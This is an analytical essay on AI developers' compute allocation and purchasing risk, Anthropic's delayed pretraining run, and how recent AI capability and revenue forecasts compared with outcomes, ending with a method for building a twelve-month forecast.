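Most of the compute a developer buys for research never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending at all three companies went to experiments, machine-written training data and unreleased models.

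These shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to convert estimated FLOP into dollars using assumed rental prices and chip efficiency. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo models cuts the company's share to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Developers also divide their compute between research and customers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between them in 2025, after giving research more in 2024. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a 60–40 split. Anthropic's research share then rose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of the company's compute spending went to training, research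 and internal use, and at most 27% to paying customers. If final runs took a tenth of the research share, as at OpenAI in 2024, they used only about 7% of Anthropic's compute spending, so the company had plenty of room to enlarge them by taking compute from other uses.

In practice, sales help to determine how much is left for research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 with a simplified example. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute and expects to use half of it to serve customers, which would bring in $150 billion. It trains models with the other half and makes a profit of $50 billion. The table keeps his ratio of revenue to inference compute and changes the demand:

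| Revenue from customers | Compute to serve them | Compute left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

A developer's researchers get more compute when sales are disappointing and less when sales boom. So an outsider who knows exactly how much compute the developer has bought could still be wrong by a factor of three about how much it will use for training.

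A company is less squeezed for compute if it can buy more capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did, or shift chips between uses within a day. Anthropic manages all its compute as one shared pool, and a source told Axios (*AI's compute wars*, 2026) that the company schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest.

### Altman's case for investing more

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known argument for buying ever more compute in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay (reposted by Bored Reading). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That alone is discouraging, since each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last. But he also wrote that the social and economic value of these steps is "super-exponential in nature" (quoted by AI for Less Suffering), so he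 saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Whether this follows depends on how fast value grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources R adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit multiplies value by *v*. Then

value = *v*^(log₁₀ R) = R^(log₁₀ *v*)

If a tenfold increase in spending multiplies value by only 5 (*v* = 5), investors should stop at some point. If *v* is 20, each tenfold increase brings a better return than the last. Super-exponential growth means that *v* keeps rising, so it would eventually pass 10. Altman did not give a number for *v* or say when it would pass 10.

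A developer also doesn't collect all the value that its models create. Altman observes, in a passage Willison quotes on his blog, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Users gain a lot from this, but a developer has to keep improving its models just to hold its prices.

Anthropic's accounts fit the optimistic case so far. Its revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on compute grew less than fourfold. Better methods and the spread of AI coding tools also contributed to that revenue, so the comparison can't show how much of it came from the extra compute.

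### Amodei's case for holding back

Amodei also accepts that returns to compute are logarithmic, but he worries about when the revenue will arrive. When he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare for that, Anthropic would have had to commit to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. Amodei said there would be "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" if revenue then came to only $800 billion.

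Small errors in the growth rate cause much larger shortfalls than that. At fivefold growth, revenue would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth arrived a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

Patel asked how this caution fit with Amodei's hunch that AI would match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Amodei said he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars, which might take one or two years after the technology arrived, or conceivably five. So a developer that buys compute cautiously may still expect its models to improve very quickly.

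Patel objected that such a system would be worth almost any amount of compute even without customers, because it could do AI research. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns once a company spends $50 billion a year on it. Raising the share of compute used for training from 50% to 70% makes the training budget 1.4 times larger. A tenfold increase would add an estimated 3.6 to 9.2 ECI points, as given earlier, so this smaller increase would add about 0.5 to 1.3 points with methods held fixed. Amodei would rather use the extra $20 billion to serve customers or hire engineers. His argument is weaker if compute for experiments also speeds up the search for better methods, an effect this calculation leaves out.

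Demand has since been closer to the high forecast than the low one. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, concludes that Altman increasingly looks right and that Anthropic will probably suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic did run short of compute, and as a result it paid too much for some of what it bought and turned away some sales. The opposite mistake, buying too much, was far more dangerous because it could have ended the company.

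### Rising compute prices

Buying compute early looks better if its price will rise, and Dwarkesh Patel argues on his blog that it will. Anthropic's revenue grows about tenfold a year, while a laboratory's compute grows only about threefold. For both trends to continue, laboratories must earn higher margins, use a larger share of their compute to serve customers, or face higher compute prices. Patel estimates that Anthropic's margin on inference has already risen from 40% in 2025 to over 80% for its Fable models, so it can't rise much further. Laboratories also don't want to take much more compute away from research, so he expects compute prices to rise.

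When Patel wrote, market prices had risen at least 40% from their low in February 2026. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the market rate. Patel calculates that an H100 able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the price at the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is also outgrowing supply, with demand growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold.

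Supply can't easily catch up. Patel breaks the threefold yearly growth into better chips (1.4×), new factories (1.2×) and production lines switching from phones and other devices to AI chips (1.8×). He expects the switching to run out around the end of 2027, with AI using 86% of one of the most advanced types of chip production. Better chips and new factories alone would give growth of about 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take more than four years.

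Similar arguments have been wrong before. Patel cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who bet in 1980 that a basket of metals would become more expensive and lost because producers and users adapted, but Patel thinks chip supply is much less flexible than mining. A reader replied that Chinese models with downloadable weights offer similar services at a fraction of the price, which would limit what the leading laboratories can charge and therefore what they can pay for chips.

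Forecasters who estimate compute growth from spending have to account for increases in the price of compute. If a company spends four times as much but pays 40% more for the same capacity, its compute grows only 2.9-fold.

### Three times or ten times: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute must sign contracts now for next year's compute. It can buy three times as much for $30 billion or ten times as much for $100 billion, and it has $50 billion in reserve. If the return on compute is high, the smaller purchase earns $70 billion and the larger one $220 billion. If the return is low, they earn $30 billion and $40 billion.

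| Plan | Profit, high return | Profit, low return | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 3× | $40 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Buy 10× | $120 billion | −$60 billion | $30 billion |
| Buy 3× with an option on the rest | $75 billion | −$5 billion | $35 billion |
| Buy 10×, recover half the cost of spare chips | $120 billion | −$25 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Buy 10×, recover a tenth of that cost | $120 billion | −$53 billion | $33.5 billion |

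The tenfold purchase earns more on average than the threefold one whenever the chance of a high return is above 43%. But a low return would cost the developer $60 billion, which is more than its reserves. If high and low returns were equally likely, the developer would be taking a 50% chance of bankruptcy for an average gain of $10 billion.

In the third plan, the developer pays $5 billion for the right to buy the remaining $70 billion of capacity after seeing some results. The extra chips arrive late, so in the high-return case it earns $180 billion instead of $220 billion. The plan still has a better average than either of the first two, and its worst outcome is a loss of $5 billion. If the option cost more than $10 billion, the immediate tenfold purchase would have the better average.

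The last two plans depend on finding another use for the chips. In the low-return case, the developer has $70 billion worth of capacity that isn't worth using for training. It survives if it can recover half the cost by serving more customers with its existing models or renting out the chips, but it still goes bankrupt if it recovers only a tenth. A recovery that small is most likely when the developer most needs the money, because disappointing models would probably leave its competitors with spare chips too.

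Real contracts contain some of this flexibility. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). Leaving would cost Anthropic about three months' rent instead of several years'. But SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, could also end the deal, and PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX has also found another use for its chips. It built data centres for its own models and now rents some of the capacity to competitors.

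Suppliers can also take on part of the risk. Banks and an investment firm will finance a company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to cover losses if Anthropic defaults. This makes a large purchase possible for a developer that could not bear all the risk, but it shifts part of the risk to the supplier rather than removing it.

### Checks before and during a run

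Developers use small trial runs to predict the loss of a large run and to decide which new methods to include. Because they contract for capacity far in advance, they usually run these trials on chips they have already committed to pay for. The results can change how a developer uses that year's compute, but come too late to change how much it bought.

Once the main run starts, engineers compare its loss with the forecast. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises an account by the team that trained GPT-4.5. The team relied on loss measured on internal company code kept out of the training data, because public benchmarks too often overlap with that data. During the run, a rare fault in a routine that adds up numbers caused errors without any warning, and the engineers took a long time to find it.

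A stopping rule sets out what the team will do when such a fault appears. In a hypothetical 90-day run, the team sees after 30 days that the final loss is on track to be 1% above the forecast. By the scaling laws described earlier, the finished model could be no better than one from a sound run with 2.7 times less compute. Finishing would take another 60 days, and starting again would take 90. If the engineers have found the fault, the extra month gets them the full benefit of the compute. If they haven't, the new run may repeat the error.

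A developer that stops a training run early still pays rent on the chips but can use them for something else, so a run is worth abandoning when the chips would be more useful for experiments, RL or serving customers. Before starting, a team can also decide how far the loss may drift from its predicted value before it stops to investigate, which makes it harder to continue just because it hopes the run will recover.

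In spring 2025, the GPT-4.5 team said of pretraining that OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", because good training data had become scarcer than chips. Anthropic, by contrast, said in its 2026 filing that across its business as a whole, customers consistently want more compute than it has.

### What leaders have reason to say

Executives who talk about the returns on compute are also raising money, recruiting staff and competing for customers. OpenAI, which had bought somewhat more compute than Anthropic, told investors that this gave it an advantage. Anthropic's Amodei said that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly. Both statements may have been sincere, but each made the company's own purchase look wise.

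What a company says also depends on its audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and presents Anthropic as a fairly normal business. In the same prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it could lose to its competitors if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. Amodei puts much more weight on the danger of AI improving AI in his essays for the general public.

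Contracts are better evidence of what a company believes than interviews are, since the company loses money if it signs a contract based on a mistaken belief. But a contract alone doesn't show how capable the company expects its models to become. A large purchase could reflect high hopes for the next model, strong demand for the current one or fear that prices will rise.

### Anthropic's postponed run

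Sometimes a developer has the compute to train a model but chooses to wait. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main reasons, which are to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He says no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

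Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The pause covers only the large run. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

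The wait probably wastes little compute. Six weeks of compute costs Anthropic about $4.6 billion at the third-quarter rate, but most of that pays for other work, and a company short of capacity can use the freed chips for experiments or customers. The main loss is time. If Anthropic lost all six weeks of progress, its models would score 1.6 ECI points lower at the industry's recent pace, or 3.2 points lower at twice that pace. This is about the margin of error on a single model's score, so outsiders are unlikely to see the delay in benchmark results.

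They have no other way to check it either, according to the blog Tech Trenches, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The blogger also notes that Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. He believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, but he doubts that it gave up much.

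A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the pause might have a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its compute for their later training, which would make the pause a normal gap between runs. Another replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose such a public deception. Lifland of the AI Futures Project reviews Amodei's whole essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and calls it a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

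Outside evaluators could settle whether a run really started late. In September, Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, permanently, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully kept the promise, partly because real access would expose the trade secrets they compete on.

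## How recent forecasts compared with events

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that he had expected too little progress.

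His formal forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model had 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) expected lower scores than Todd did. The median expert predicted 75%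 on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems on 12 June 2026. If every error had made a problem impossible to get right, a score of 40% on the old test would have meant solving 69% of the problems without errors. Some of the later rise could therefore come from the corrections, but Todd's forecast would still have been far too low.

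His example of METR's time horizons is weaker. Todd writes that most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and that AI reached this in April. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the panel made these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, while Todd had forecast 6. On 8 May METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours. This exceeded only the public's median, though more than seven months of the year remained.

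Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

A review in October is bound to find more forecasts that were too low than too high, because a year-end forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. A score of 94% in September, by contrast, already shows that a year-end forecast of 32% was too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 is still unresolved, but he suspects it was too optimistic.

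### Mathematics

The largest miss was about when AI would solve major open problems. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. AI solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

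LEAP's experts came closer. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The median works out to 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years, so even these experts would have been surprised by success in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027, because he expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

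### Forecasts for 2025

An earlier survey did much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives the dates as 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results:

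| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
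| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated progress is therefore too sweeping. These forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but Todd, writing more than six months later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

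The forecasters were an unusual group, though. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a person's timeline for transformative AI seems to be a poor guide to how well they will forecast next year's scores.

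The revenue forecast was wrong partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts annualised revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which even from that starting figure would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in the survey, writes on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

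### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The group can grade the scenario by comparing how long events took with how long it predicted they would take. If events move at 75% of the predicted pace, an event predicted for 12 months after publication happens after 16 months.

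The AI Futures Project first graded its *AI 2027* forecasts in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The group had expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the top score was 74.5%. It had also expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but the company didn't reach that valuation until October. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

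By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). But the group had meanwhile dropped its old benchmark and compute predictions from the calculation, so the rise doesn't show that events had caught up by that much. The result also depends on how the predictions are weighted. In February, the median over individual predictions was already 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about compute. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened, and public concern about AI has grown much less than predicted. Revenue, however, is now well ahead. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

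### Comparing the groups

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress, followed by AI experts, who also expected it to be slower than it was. He finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

Whether experts or superforecasters expect more AI progress has changed over time. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected slightly more. Their median forecast for when AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.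 The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, overestimated progress in climate technology and clearly outperformed educated members of the public.

Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score because they seldom include a probability or a test that could prove them wrong. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true and complained that it was too vague to check properly.

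Forecasts have often missed even without AI's recent speed-up. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them publicly. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

### Two errors

Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he often picked a number halfway between the old pace of progress and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. On the ECI, the two trends are 6 and 14 points a year, so the halfway rate is 10. Over 18 months, that rate predicts a gain of 15 points instead of 21, a difference of about five months of progress at the faster pace.

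A single number halfway between the two trends was a reasonable compromise when the new trend was only months old, but neither trend predicts that number. A forecaster who is unsure which trend will continue should give a range wide enough to include both.

His other error was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. When ability rises steadily, the S-shaped curves described earlier turn it into a steady rise in the log-odds of success:

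log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the score as a fraction. A score of 20% means odds of one success to four failures, and ln(0.25) is −1.39.

| Rise in score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | −3.89 | −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | −2.20 | −1.99 | 0.20 |

In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as going from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees a model gain two percentage points near the bottom of the scale and predicts the same gain next time will guess far too low.

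The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise for nine months in a straight line gives 66%, while extending it in log-odds gives 88%, much closer to the actual 94%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% in December 2024 would have predicted only 54% in log-odds and 52% in a straight line. Even with log-odds, which correct for the shape of the curve, the forecast depended heavily on whether the period being extended included o3's jump.

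### Was compute misjudged, or its return?

Few of these forecasts included an estimate of how much compute developers would use. Suppose someone expects a tenfold increase in training compute to add 7 index points, and the best score rises by 14. We can't tell from the score alone whether compute grew a hundredfold, each tenfold increase added twice as many points as expected, or better methods made up the difference.

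A few forecasts estimated the inputs separately. In 2020 Cotra used trends in spending, chip prices and methods to estimate when AI would become transformative. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that her estimates of spending and compute per dollar were close. She had assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by 200% a year. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second, so her forecast of effective compute would have been 65 times too low even if her hardware figures had been exact. She had based her efficiency estimate mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements.

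Other forecasters overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding it plausible that much more RL and larger training runs would bring a time horizon of eight hours, at 50% success, by August 2025. Developers did scale up RL and train larger models, but no such jump followed. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. This was roughly 50% faster, a much smaller speedup than the one he had thought plausible.

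AI 2027 may have overestimated how much progress additional compute would bring. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that compute was mostly on schedule while benchmarks and other measures lagged. However, the group also guessed that nobody had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, so the largest training runs may have been smaller than forecast. The group says most of its uncertainty about dates comes from uncertainty about what capability a given amount of compute will produce.

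The essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) based its forecast of AGI by 2027 on expected growth in compute and efficiency. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong prediction, that models with downloadable weights would fade away, is a poor test of how much progress additional compute brings.

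These cases are too few to show whether the next forecast will be too high or too low. The forecasting errors covered in Todd's review are also not independent, since the same few models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, where RL works best. A forecaster who makes a large upward correction because everyone's forecasts were too low in 2026 would assume that the next year will resemble one unusually fast period.

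### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. At the end of 2025 it moved them later, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that he now expected events "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A few months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

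METR's report on Anthropic prompted a much larger revision on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

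They calculate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. To update the model, they ran it with many settings and kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. Half of those runs produced the superhuman researcher by February 2027. The dates were later when they also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

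The filtering makes sense if the model is sound and events followed one of its less likely paths. But a result the model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the model, and its least likely paths are its least tested. The group lists possible faults but reaches no strong conclusion about which one is responsible. Most of its methods draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so the rough agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

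Three days later Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium problem in 88 hours.

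Patel concedes that AI has mostly solved problems that people had already posed, and has not founded new branches of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because a laboratory mainly wants a training recipe that works and can do without a deep theory of why. He still needs to overcome a weakness in this comparison, which is that checking a finished proof by computer takes little compute, whereas testing a training recipe at full scale can take an enormous amount. One reader who uses AI at work every day objected that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agreed that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness.

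*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the acceleration in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Cotra as wanting far more and better concrete evidence, and describes the people raising the alarm as a small world. When members of a small group revise their forecast dates in the same week after reading the same partly redacted report, their revisions amount to little more than one new piece of evidence.

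### Why others expect a longer wait

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people should have changed their views months earlier because of the companies' own statements, without needing three METR researchers to confirm them.

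Naam questions whether benchmarks can support such dates. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation around 2040. Patel hosted a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November and summarised it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil questions what better software can achieve with a fixed stock of chips and data. He thinks there is too little evidence that the feedback loop would last through many tenfold improvements.

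Erdil doesn't expect a slow year. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo also agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart, and the outcome won't clearly show whose view was better. An observer who initially trusts them equally, and takes Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, should give Erdil's view 62% if there has been no explosion by 2029, and Kokotajlo's 71% if there has been one.

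## Building a forecast for the next twelve months

Someone who wants to know in December 2026 how good the best AI model will be a year later, and how much that depends on compute, can work in five steps:

1. Choose an outcome that somebody else will measure, and write down exactly what counts.
2. Extend the recent trend by a year.
3. Adjust for compute growing faster or slower than the trend already assumes.
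4. Estimate the uncertainty at each link, including the chance that the trend breaks.
5. Give probabilities for the outcome, separately for each amount of compute.

The forecast can start from release dates, because a leading model's release date has predicted its scores at least as well as its training compute has.

### Date and compute in a back-test

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict a model's benchmark score. Two predict the score directly from either release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, and then convert it into a score. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, which the website Chatbot Arena calculates from users' choices between two models' answers. PC-1 is the single number for each model that best summarises a table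 of many models' results on many benchmarks. To predict a score from release date through Elo, for example, the researchers used a straight line to predict Elo from the date and an S-shaped curve to convert Elo into a score. They fitted the line only to record-setting models and the curve to all models.

For the back-test they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only on models that set a record, across six benchmarks. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points:

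| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted clearly better than compute on the two-step routes and slightly worse on the direct one. In a separate test on all models, not only the record-setters, compute was the better predictor, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. Developers release small, weak models all the time, so the date is a poor guide to how well an arbitrary model performs. At the frontier, though, the date reflects everything that improves from year to year, including methods, which a FLOP count leaves out.

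A twelve-month forecast is probably harder than these errors suggest, because there were few record-setting models and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

Pimpale and colleagues then predicted the scores of AI agents in January 2026 by using the date to forecast Elo ratings, and those ratings to forecast scores. They used Elo even though PC-1 had done a little better, because Elo ratings were available for almost every leading model. They made one forecast for a basic set-up, in which the model gets a command line, Python and a file editor, and another for the best set-up anyone had published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled between the two, from about 33% in the basic set-up to 62% in the best public one.

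| Benchmark | Forecast, basic set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The SWE-bench result is Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4.5. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists it beside 80.0% for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI used the other two results to grade the AI Digest survey described earlier.

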